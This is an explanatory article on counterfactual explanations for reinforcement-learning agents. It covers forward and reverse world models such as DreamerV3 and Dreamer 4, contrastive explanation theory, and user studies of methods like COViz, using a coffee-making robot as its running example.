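# Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement-learning agents using forward and reverse world models

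## What are people asking when they ask why an agent did something?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to do a task such as playing a video game, driving a car or controlling a robot. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to increase its total score. The trained agent is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why it chose a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to give people the reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

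Some agents also learn a world model, which represents how the environment changes when the agent acts. A forward world model takes the present situation and an action and predicts what comes next. A reverse world model takes an outcome and the action just before it and generates the earlier situation. Either can produce scenes that never took place, and seeing them may help a person understand the agent better. Which scene they need depends on what they want to know, which is hard to tell from the question "why did you do that?"

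### The robot and the milk

A household robot has learned to make coffee in a kitchen where the milk was always in the fridge. One morning somebody leaves the carton on the kitchen table. The robot takes a cup, drives to the fridge, and keeps opening and shutting the door without making any coffee. The owner wants to know why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested reverse-model explanations on people using a simulated coffee-making robot with much the same problem.

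The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, what its gripper holds and where the milk is. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as drive forward or close its gripper. After each action, the environment changes to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number determined by a rule the designers chose. For example, the reward might be 1 when a finished coffee is on the counter and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It can specify a single action, π(s) = a, or give every action a probability, π(a | s). Often the agent has only partial information about the state, which Saulières calls an *observation*. When the fridge door is shut, for instance, the robot's camera image doesn't show whether the milk is inside.

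With a reward that arrives only at the end, the robot would learn little if every action had to pay off at once. The agent therefore learns to maximise the *return*, a sum over all the rewards still to come. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a coffee 20 steps away contributes 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, and a coffee 40 steps away about 0.68. With γ = 0.9 the coffee 40 steps away contributes less than 0.02, so almost none of the reward reaches the first step.

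How does a trip to the fridge come to look worthwhile? The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. A classic method called Q-learning corrects its estimate of this value after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state and α is the size of the correction. The estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. Value spreads backwards from the finished coffee to the pouring, then to the milk, then to the fridge door. After enough runs, "drive to the fridge" has a high value, although the agent has never received a reward at the fridge.

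Many agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the training process samples repeatedly. In this robot's buffer, the milk is in the fridge every morning. Moving the carton to a table doesn't change the trained network's weights, and its training included no examples of what a carton on a table is useful for.

An agent without a world model has values or a policy, but nothing that predicts what the kitchen will look like once the door is open. To find out what another action would have led to, somebody has to try that action in the kitchen or build a separate simulator. A model-based agent learns an approximation of the environment, Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Its use for explanation is a by-product. Singh and colleagues point out that engineers mostly add such a model so that the agent can practice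 in simulation when real trials are slow or costly.

### Causes that lie in the past or the future

Most methods for explaining neural networks were developed for classifiers. A bank's classifier, for example, takes in a loan application and outputs "accept" or "reject", and an explanation has to connect that input with that output. A policy also takes in an input and outputs a single choice, so many classifier methods carry over directly, as Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge. One such method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output. For the coffee robot, it would probably highlight the fridge door. That may correctly identify the pixels that influenced the robot's choice, but it wouldn't show that the choice had to do with coffee.

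They argue that classifier methods miss how an agent's states are connected over time. The robot is in front of the fridge because of what it did earlier, and it went there because of something that was to happen later. In their example, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and stepping on ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right. One answer is that it had picked up the blue key earlier. Another is that its goal, the blue lock, is to the right. A third is that it trades safety for speed, so it takes a route across the ice. All three can be true of the same move, and a method that looks only at the agent's current square finds none of them.

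Gajcin and Dusparic also mention a more practical obstacle. Methods for explaining classifiers often rely on the classifier's labelled training data, and reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent. The closest is a replay buffer, which records what happened but has no labels for what the agent should have done.

So a complete answer to the owner's question would cover everything from the training history to a coffee that has not been made yet. Nobody wants all of that, and the owner was asking for only a small part of it.

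### Why that and not this

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews work in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. It finds that people ask "why P rather than Q?" more than "why P?", which Miller considers more important for the field than most of the other findings. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P, which happened, the *fact*, and Q, which did not, the *foil*. Speakers very often leave the foil out.

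His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is that she left the door closed. It fails if the foil is that she turned on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. In a similar example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), someone drinks water. Thirst explains why he drank at all, but not why he didn't drink tea. Likewise, "Because coffee needs milk" tells the coffee robot's owner why it went to the fridge rather than staying by the cups, but not why it went there when the owner can see the carton on the table.

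Lipton's Difference Condition says that a good answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For the owner with the table in mind, a suitable cause is that trips to the fridge had ended in coffee throughout training and trips to the table had not. Lipton thought contrastive questions were easier to answer than plain ones because the answer requires much less than a full causal history. Miller warns designers that giving two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, loses this advantage because the person still has to find the difference between them.

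People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and the foil is then usually what they had expected. The foil also tends to resemble the fact. For example, people are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?" (*Contrastive Explanation*, 2018). In reinforcement learning, the foil is typically a *counterfactual action*, one that the user expected or wanted but the agent did not take.

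Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber also allow for plain questions of fact, which people ask because they are curious about how something fits into the world. According to the summary in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Ruben doubts that explanation is always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for it even if it were. The dispute matters little for the robot at the fridge, because its owner expected coffee and so is asking a contrastive question.

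People often ask why a robot did something without stating the foil, the alternative they have in mind. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Why-questions made up 9.8% of these, and only 28% of the why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?". A method that needs a counterfactual action as input will therefore often have to ask for one or guess. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil, which seems reasonable for a robot with a fixed routine but harder for one without.

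The same participants did not think why-questions especially important. On a scale from 1 to 5, why-questions had an estimated mean rating of 3.58, which placed them eleventh of twelve categories. Questions about potential problems came first at 4.01, and many of these were what-ifs, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. This could be a problem for a field that focuses on why-questions, though the ranking might be different if participants had seen more failures. The videos came from public robot demonstrations, where things go well, and only a few of the written reports contained a failure. People who have watched a robot fold a shirt properly have little reason to ask why it did so.

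### Three questions and two directions

The owner's "why?" can stand for at least three requests, and they call for different machinery.

The owner may want to know what the agent expected to happen. Given the state in which the robot acted and the action it took, the forward world model predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back in with a further action produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted future states. For the coffee robot, the rollout would show the door opening to reveal a carton of milk. Comparing this with the real shelf, which is empty, explains much of what the robot did. However, the rollout may not show what the agent expected when it acted, because an agent may use its world model only for practice during training. In that case, the policy did not use the prediction of milk to choose the robot's action.

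Or the owner may ask what would have happened if the robot had acted otherwise, say by driving to the table. Answering this requires the forward model again, with the counterfactual action in place of the real one. The result is a *counterfactual trajectory*, the states that would have followed. However, a model trained only on kitchens with the milk in the fridge may well predict a bare table. An ordinary forward prediction is also only a plausible future. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a true counterfactual must also keep the hidden circumstances of the original moment fixed.

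The remaining question is what would have had to be different for the robot to act otherwise. Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't pick up the milk after opening the fridge door. The foil is the action "pick up the milk", and its outcome is a robot with a carton in its gripper. A forward model can't answer this question, because it predicts later states and the unknown state is an earlier one. A reverse world model estimates Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each earlier state given the later state and the action between them. Given the carton in the gripper and the action of picking it up, it should generate an open fridge with milk on the shelf. Singh and colleagues call this the counterfactual state. They argue that it is the informative part, because a user who names the action they wanted can usually work out what it would have led to, but doesn't know the situation in which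 the agent would have chosen it. Strictly, a reverse model only generates a situation in which the action leads to the outcome, so one has to run the policy to find out whether it would choose that action there.

Writers apply the word "counterfactual" to both the action and the state, which causes some confusion. Miller uses "foil" for the outcome that did not happen and "counterfactual" for the imagined case in which the cause is missing. In work on classifiers, a counterfactual explanation nearly always answers a question about the input: given that the model decided y for input x, how could x change so that the model decides y′ instead? Only the request for a different situation has that form. Methods for answering it are also less developed. Saulières notes that they are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive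 Systems* (2026) reports that they have so far been limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### What the owner can do about it

In one of the questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, a person asks why the robot put the tools where it did, "so next time I can find them". The person wants to act on the answer. Singh and colleagues call an explanation *actionable* when its information helps people act in response to the system. What counts as actionable depends on who is asking. A developer who learns that the milk never moved during training can shuffle the groceries and train the robot again. The owner can't retrain the robot but can put the milk back in the fridge, so the owner needs an explanation that mentions the fridge.

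In the paper's example, a robot's user doesn't realise that the colour of a pallet affects what the robot does. Once the user sees what the scene should have looked like, they can easily change it without changing the policy.

Some psychological research supports answering questions about failures in this way. In studies that Miller reviews, people explained successful actions mainly by goals, but gave more weight to a missing precondition when something had blocked the action. In one example, Fred wanted a coffee but did not have enough money. When people imagine how a bad outcome could have gone differently, they also tend to undo things that somebody had control over. In one study, they undid a man's decision to stop at a bar rather than the abnormal traffic that had also delayed him. An empty shelf fits both findings, because it is a missing precondition that somebody in the house had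 control over.

A generated scene can still be useless. Gajcin and Dusparic list properties that a good counterfactual should have, and several apply to the kitchen. It should involve only changes that the person can make, which rules out telling a loan applicant to be younger or showing the kitchen with the fridge built into another wall. It should also change few things. If the generated kitchen differs from the real one in the milk, the chairs and the light, the owner can't tell which of them matters. Ideally, it would include the steps for reaching the desired state, which they call recourse. A single picture of that state doesn't show the steps, though the owner can work them out when the only change is a carton of milk.

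Researchers often judge a counterfactual explanation by its closeness to the original case, assuming that the smallest change is the best advice. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 crowd-workers in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* and found that people preferred the closest explanation in only 63.81% of cases. How much effort a change seems to require also matters. The study was small and concerned classifiers, but the gap could easily be wider for images, because switching on the kitchen light changes nearly every pixel yet takes the owner no effort.

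All of this assumes that the robot will respond once the owner changes its environment. Singh and colleagues say this requires a robust policy, and they hypothesize that people can control an agent this way. Their participants had to identify what had gone wrong in the simulated kitchen, but they could not move the milk to test whether the robot would respond.

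## How does a world model simulate an action the agent did not take?

Singh and colleagues built their explanations on DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). DreamerV3 simultaneously learns a world model, a policy (called the *actor*) and a *critic*, which estimates the expected return from a given state. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games and the control of simulated robots.

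The actor trains inside the world model by trying actions whose results the model predicts, so the model has to accept any action as input. It can therefore also simulate an action that a user asks about.

### The parts of the model

DreamerV3's world model has six components. In the formulas below, $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and φ stands for the learned weights. The sign ~ means the model samples from a probability distribution, and a hat marks a prediction.

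The *sequence model* keeps a running summary of everything so far:

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The formula for the current summary $h_t$ combines the previous summary $h_{t-1}$, the previous image code $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action. It is the only one of the six formulas that contains an action, so any counterfactual action must go there.

The *encoder* compresses the current image into a code:

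$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The code is a series of choices from fixed lists, with 24 options per list in the 25-million-parameter version. Nobody assigns meanings to the options, so there is no entry for "milk". The encoder takes in the summary as well as the image because one image is often not enough. With the fridge door shut, the kitchen looks the same whether or not the robot has already taken the milk out. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts this with an influential earlier world model by Ha and Schmidhuber, whose encoder used only the current image.

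Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the *latent state*, the model's compressed representation of the situation. The actor and the critic take the latent state as input, not the image.

The *dynamics predictor* produces the same kind of code as the encoder, but without the image:

$$\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The remaining three components read something out of the latent state. The *decoder* turns it back into an image, the *reward predictor* estimates the reward at that step, and the *continue predictor* estimates whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0):

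$$\hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \qquad \hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \qquad \hat c_t \sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

### A code with an image and a code without one

An image code can come from either the dynamics predictor or the encoder. Suppose the coffee robot has just opened the fridge. The dynamics predictor receives only the summary, which covers the approach and the pull on the door. In training, those steps always led to a carton on the shelf, so the predictor produces a code for that scene. The encoder also receives the camera image, which shows an empty shelf. Oh calls the encoder's distribution the *posterior* and the predictor's the *prior*.

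Training pulls the two together. It measures their disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

For example, suppose a code has only two options, "carton" and "empty". The predictor gives "carton" 95%, while the encoder gives "empty" 99%. The divergence is then 0.99 ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.95), or about 2.9. DreamerV3 ignores any total divergence below 1, so 2.9 would cause a correction. But the shelf was never empty during training, so this correction never happened.

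Training mostly adjusts the predictor. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoder so that its codes become easier to predict. This helps the agent learn, but it may make explanations worse. A small detail that changes unpredictably, such as the label on a carton, could be lost from the latent state and therefore from any picture made from it.

Once the two distributions mostly agree, the predicted code can replace the encoded one as input to the sequence model, the actor and the decoder. The model can then continue for many steps with no new images, which Hafner and colleagues call imagination. In one demonstration, they gave the model five images from a 3D maze and the full list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames. They did the same with a four-legged robot and with Minecraft. Anybody can compare these predicted frames with the real ones because the actions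 came from recordings, but no such recording exists for an action that nobody took.

### Building the counterfactual trajectory

Suppose that at step $t$ the coffee robot, holding a cup, turned right towards the fridge. The owner expected it to turn left, towards the table. Following Singh and colleagues, a diamond marks anything counterfactual, so the left turn is $a_t^\diamond$. The procedure is:

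1. Run the recorded images and actions through the encoder and the sequence model up to step $t$. This gives the latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ in which the robot made its choice.
2. Put the left turn in place of the right turn and update the summary: $h_{t+1}^\diamond = f_\phi(h_t, z_t, a_t^\diamond)$.
3. Predict the next image code without an image: $\hat z_{t+1}^\diamond \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}^\diamond)$.
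4. Choose the next action, feed it in, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the explanation needs.
5. Decode each latent state into an image.

This is the ordinary loop for generating a rollout, except for the substituted action, and it requires no retraining. Oh sets out the loop as a general algorithm. Singh and colleagues need only one pass, from the counterfactual action to the counterfactual next state, because they then go back from that state to the situation before it to build their explanation.

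It helps to run the robot's real action through the model too. Otherwise the owner compares a sharp camera recording of the right turn with a blurry prediction of the left turn, and some of the differences come from the model rather than the action. Since the codes are random samples, two rollouts with identical actions can also differ. The carton might be on the table in one sample and missing in the next, so the owner needs to see several samples to tell how uncertain the model is.

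### Who chooses the next action?

Step 4 does not specify who picks the later actions, and the explanation depends on that choice. People tend to ask about whole activities, such as going to the table, but the agent chooses one small movement at a time. Turning left is only the first of perhaps a dozen movements the owner has in mind.

| Later actions come from | What the rollout would probably show | What the owner can learn from it |
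|---|---|---|
| the policy | The robot turns left, turns back and drives to the fridge. | One different movement would not have changed the plan. |
| the owner | The robot drives to the table and closes its gripper. | What the model predicts a trip to the table would achieve. |
| the owner as far as the table, then the policy | If the model predicts milk in the gripper, the robot takes it to the cup and makes coffee. | Whether the robot can finish the job once it has the milk. |
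| the recording of the real run | The robot repeats its drive to the fridge from the wrong position and hits a cupboard. | Very little. |

If the policy chooses the actions, the rollout shows how the agent tends to behave. For example, the owner sees that the robot goes back to the fridge even after being pointed at the table. A rollout in which the owner chooses every action contains none of the agent's decisions. It may show the robot collecting milk from the table, and the owner could wrongly expect the robot to do that by itself. Any explanation of this kind should therefore state who chose the actions.

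Handing over control at the table seems the most useful option for this owner. If the robot makes coffee in the rollout once it has the milk, its problem is finding the milk, and the owner could try giving it the carton. This works only if the model predicts milk on the table, which is doubtful given its training.

DreamerV3 can easily produce a rollout in which the policy chooses the actions, because Hafner and colleagues train the actor on such rollouts, each about 15 steps long. In the real environment, the agent samples an action from the actor without looking ahead, so a rollout for the owner has to be simulated separately.

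### Images, rewards and values

The decoded image is the most obvious thing to show. It shows only what the agent's camera would see, so a change behind the robot stays invisible. The image can also be very small. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 works with images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which a carton across the room might cover two or three pixels. Small images matter less in Singh and colleagues' simulated kitchen, which consists of square tiles with one object each.

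The decoder also reconstructs the agent's other inputs. In Minecraft, these include a count of every item the agent carries and its health and hunger levels. A display could therefore show "milk: 1" next to the picture, which is easier to read than a few white pixels in a gripper.

Predicted rewards show when, according to the model, the agent would achieve something. If the robot is rewarded only for a finished coffee, the predicted reward will be close to zero until the coffee is finished. A 15-step rollout may stop before then, in which case the owner learns nothing from the rewards.

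The critic's values cover what comes afterwards. Adding the discounted rewards along a rollout of $k$ steps to the discounted value $\hat v$ of its last state gives an estimate of the whole return:

$$\hat G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,i-1}\,\hat r_{t+i} + \gamma^{k}\,\hat v(s_{t+k})$$

This assumes the continue predictor predicts that the episode will last through all $k$ steps. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997 and trains its actor on a weighted average of such estimates. Suppose neither rollout contains a reward in its 15 steps, and the critic assigns a value of 0.9 to the last state on the way to the fridge and 0.3 to the last state at the table. The estimates are then 0.86 and 0.29. From these numbers, the owner can see which trip the agent's own estimates favour, but not why.

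Unlike the action value Q(s, a) in Q-learning, DreamerV3's critic scores states, not actions. Comparing two actions therefore requires running the world model with each and scoring the resulting states. Each score estimates the return if the current policy acts from that state onward. If the owner has steered the robot to the table, a value of 0.3 there estimates what this robot would achieve from the table, and a robot with a better policy might achieve more.

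The critic predicts a whole distribution of returns, which can have more than one peak, and a single value can hide this. If the robot is equally likely to make coffee or get stuck, the average is about 0.5, although neither outcome has that return. A display with both peaks would be more accurate but harder for most people to read.

Seeing the predicted images and values together can help locate a fault. Wenninghoff and Schwammberger point out in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* that a Dreamer-type agent's performance depends on the fidelity of its world model as well as on its actor. If the predicted image shows milk in an empty fridge, the world model's prediction is wrong. If the image correctly shows an empty shelf but the value stays high, the critic is more likely at fault.

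### Models that cannot draw

Everything about images so far depends on the decoder, and many world models don't have one. MuZero, a system from DeepMind that learned board games and Atari games, uses three functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(x_{1:t}) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k)$$

MuZero's first network turns the observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts a reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and outputs action probabilities $p$ and a value $v$. One can feed in a counterfactual action at any point and read off the predicted rewards and values. But the latent state is a list of numbers, and MuZero has no network trained to turn those numbers into an image. They may not contain enough information for one, because training only required them to predict rewards, values and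 actions. For example, the latent state need not record the colour of the kitchen wall if that colour never affects the reward.

MuZero chooses actions using simulated futures that people can't view, which makes its choices awkward to explain. Before each move, it searches through many possible action sequences in latent space and usually plays the action the search visited most. DreamerV3's simulated futures are easy to view, but its actor chooses actions without using them.

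Dropping the decoder lets a model keep only what decisions require, though Oh describes this as a trade-off against staying tied to what the sensors record. In DreamerV3 the decoder produces pictures for people and also helps train the model. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that the reconstruction loss forces all the information in the observations through the model's hidden state. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals on 14 tasks, they found that the agent's performance depended mostly on this loss. *MuDreamer* nevertheless replaces it, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) is a more recent attempt at a Dreamer without reconstruction.

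Anyone who wants images from such a model can train a separate decoder on its latent states afterwards. The decoder can recover only what the latent states have kept. It will probably fill in missing details with whatever was typical in its training data, and the user cannot tell which parts of the image came from the agent's model and which from the decoder.

### How good the pictures are in 2026

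Image quality has improved greatly since DreamerV3. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its images are 640 × 360 pixels, about 56 times as many pixels as DreamerV3's in Minecraft. It generates 21 images per second on a single graphics processor, fast enough for a person to control the simulation live with a mouse and keyboard.

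Hafner and colleagues tested this by having a human player attempt 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside different world models. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis (an earlier Minecraft model), and none in another model called Lucid. They also trained Dreamer 4 on robot videos, and people could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. With a model like this, the coffee robot's owner could drive the simulated robot to the table and see what happens, instead of naming a counterfactual action and waiting for a picture. However, the tests measured only how well the model simulates the game, so they don't show whether playing inside it helps anyone understand an agent.

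After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis added large structures that the player had never built. This failure matters for counterfactuals because they often involve actions the agent rarely takes. A model that completes the usual pattern can look convincing when people act as usual but be wrong about these rarer actions.

Dreamer 4 withholds the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so the task can affect predictions only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, a model of a kitchen could learn to predict coffee just because the task was to make coffee. The network also learns its predictions from ordinary stretches of play, because training only on successful ones would make the predicted futures too optimistic.

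World models still have short memories. Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, so if a simulated robot looks away from a table for longer than that, the objects on it may be different when it looks back. Items in the player's inventory are also sometimes unclear or change from one moment to the next. If an explanation depends on whether the robot is holding milk, such an error could matter more than a blurry background. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) list errors that build up over a rollout among the field's persistent problems.

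The model must also be able to take the agent's actions as input, however good its pictures are. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates varied scenes, accepts camera movements and one general "interact" button, according to Hafner and colleagues. It could show the owner a realistic kitchen, but not how gripping the carton differs from pushing it.

*DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a world model for robots that predicts compressed image codes in latent space from a sequence of actions. A decoder with fixed weights turns these codes into images that people can inspect. In one example, the robot flips a light switch, and the predicted room becomes light or dark accordingly. A counterfactual explanation needs predictions like this, which depend on the action and include effects beyond the robot's own arm.

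## What do predicted futures explain, and do they help people?

The most direct way to explain an agent with a forward world model is to show people a rollout in which the policy chooses the actions. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) describes a prototype that does this with a DreamerV3 agent. Other researchers describe the rollout in words, compare it with what really happened, or show it beside the predicted future of a different action. Some use a simulator or a causal graph instead of a learned world model, and most of the user studies test those methods.

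### What the agent expects to happen

In Wenninghoff's prototype, a user watches the agent and asks about its last action. The prototype then generates a rollout from one or more recorded steps and estimates after each predicted step whether the agent has reached its goal. A rollout for the coffee robot could therefore stop at the first predicted picture that shows a finished coffee on the counter.

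That last picture shows the robot's goal, and the earlier ones show the route. Wenninghoff offers both because people want to know the goal behind a successful action but the beliefs behind a failure. If the robot got stuck at the fridge, its owner would presumably skip the picture of the coffee and look at the one with milk on the shelf.

The prototype is meant for developers, who can't tell from a good score whether an agent has learned the intended task or found a solution by luck. A rollout that ends somewhere odd would be a warning sign. DreamerV3's actor doesn't look ahead, so the rollout is a forecast of what the policy would do if the world model were right, not a plan that the robot was following. Wenninghoff thinks such forecasts could still help people distinguish an agent that works towards a goal from one that acts more or less at random.

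In early experiments, places in the rollouts changed when the agent returned to them, which makes the method doubtful for mazes and route planning. Wenninghoff planned two user studies, but the 2024 paper has no results from either. In one, experienced developers would judge whether an agent would solve its task, with and without the rollouts. In the other, end users would predict an agent's next actions.

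Wenninghoff and Schwammberger compare predicted states, actions, rewards and values with the observed trajectory at each step. This is meant to show whether a failure comes from the world model, the reward prediction or the value estimate. Suppose the coffee robot puts an empty cup on the counter and stops. If the world model correctly predicted the empty cup but the predicted reward was 1, the error is in the reward predictor.

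Value errors are harder to find because nobody can observe a value directly. The closest observable equivalent is the sum of discounted rewards that followed, so if a robot is rewarded only when the coffee is finished, checking its value estimate means waiting for the whole run. The paper's abstract describes demonstrations on several goal-oriented tasks and mentions no study with people.

### Putting a rollout into words

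Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, produce a written description of what the robot is doing, so its owner doesn't have to work it out from a blurry picture of a gripper. Their system, Somniloquy, adds to Dreamer a transformer of the kind that translates between human languages. The transformer turns a sequence of up to 16 latent states into text.

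Training the translator requires latent states paired with correct descriptions. A rule-based program for each environment, called the narrator, takes the true state from the simulator and describes what the agent did. The translator learns to produce the narrator's sentences from the latent states alone, so a finished robot wouldn't need the simulator. But it learns to describe only what the narrator covers, so its translations will leave out the milk if the narrator's rules do.

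Barker and Leonetti tested Somniloquy in Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft, and in a simulated 3D kitchen where the agent earns a reward for picking up each new object. They translated a plan, had the agent carry it out, and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They scored the match with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores stayed high throughout training in Crafter but were lower and less steady in the kitchen.

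This is an awkward measure for explanations of a robot's mistakes. Suppose the translation reads "The robot will take milk from the fridge," but the fridge is empty. The sentence may accurately translate a wrong prediction, which is what the owner needs to read, yet it would be scored as an error. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they can't separate the world model's errors from the translator's. They also didn't test whether the descriptions help anyone understand the agent.

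In another environment, teleporters sent the agent to random places. The researchers translated 30 rollouts from each starting point and compared each destination's frequency with its true probability. The match was only approximate, but a list like "20 times here, 10 times there" probably conveys uncertainty more easily than blurred pictures.

### What a value function has learned

An agent without a world model has no rollout to show, but its value estimates may still reflect the rules of its environment. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for such rules in an agent that had played 10 billion steps of Crafter. They trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that learns a policy and a critic but no separate world model.

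The researchers' method changes one thing in a state and records how the critic's value changes. In Crafter, for example, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each scene, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic has learned the rule, the version with both should have the highest value. It did in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ordering. A ripe plant had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

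Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, which seems too strong. The critic outputs one number and can't generate the next state, so nobody can use it to see what would follow an action. A network could also associate the combination of diamond and pickaxe with reward without predicting anything about mining. The results do show that the critic responds to the rule and not just to the sight of a diamond.

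The predicted values also helped explain why the agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 recorded episodes by walking into lava. Just before it did, the predicted value was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was almost always low. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses, whereas lava ends the episode with no penalty. The agent had usually collected most of the available rewards by then, so continuing could lose it more reward than it gained. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and became better at the two hardest tasks. A developer could act on such an explanation, though it required someone who understood the reward rule.

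### Comparing two actions

The coffee robot's owner wants to know why it went to the fridge and not the table, so predicting one future gives only half the answer. Van der Waa and colleagues addressed such questions in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in Terms of Expected Consequences* (2018). Their method combines an interpretable model with a learned transition model, which is a forward world model, according to *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022).

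COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization) shows the two futures as a video. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested it on agents driving a simulated car on a motorway. At each step, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for a few steps, and then returns the simulator to its earlier state. A green car shows what the agent did, and a red outline moves away from it to show the alternative. The simulator produces both futures, so COViz uses no learned world model.

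A drive contains far too many steps to show them all. COViz picks the ones where the choice mattered most, measured by how far apart the two futures end up in value:

$$\mathrm{Im}(s_i) = |V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})|$$

Here $p$ is the action the agent took, $q$ is the alternative, and $k$ is the number of steps, seven in the studies. In the earlier coffee robot example, the values were 0.9 on the way to the fridge and 0.3 at the table, so the importance is 0.6.

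Amitai and colleagues first tried picking steps where the two actions themselves differed most in value. The videos were nearly identical, because at those steps the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, like the coffee robot turning back to the fridge. They suggest forcing the agent to take a sequence of alternative actions instead of just one.

A user study compared COViz with *reward decomposition*, which splits the action value into one part for each kind of reward and shows the parts as bars. For the car, the bars might show a higher expected reward from staying in the right-hand lane than from driving fast. Participants saw three agents that valued lane changes, high speed and the right-hand lane differently. For each agent, they watched four scenes and answered questions about which of two rewards the agent valued more.

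The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, in four separate groups of 27 to 31. One group saw only a video summary with no explanation. In the second study, 49 other participants used all three kinds of explanation. The scores are the average fraction of correct answers:

| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
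| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than every other condition in both studies (p = 0.002 against the summary and p < 0.001 against each explanation alone). COViz and the bars did not differ significantly (p = 0.22 in the first study and 0.064 in the second). The paper reports no test of COViz alone against the summary, so it does not show whether seeing the alternative future helps by itself.

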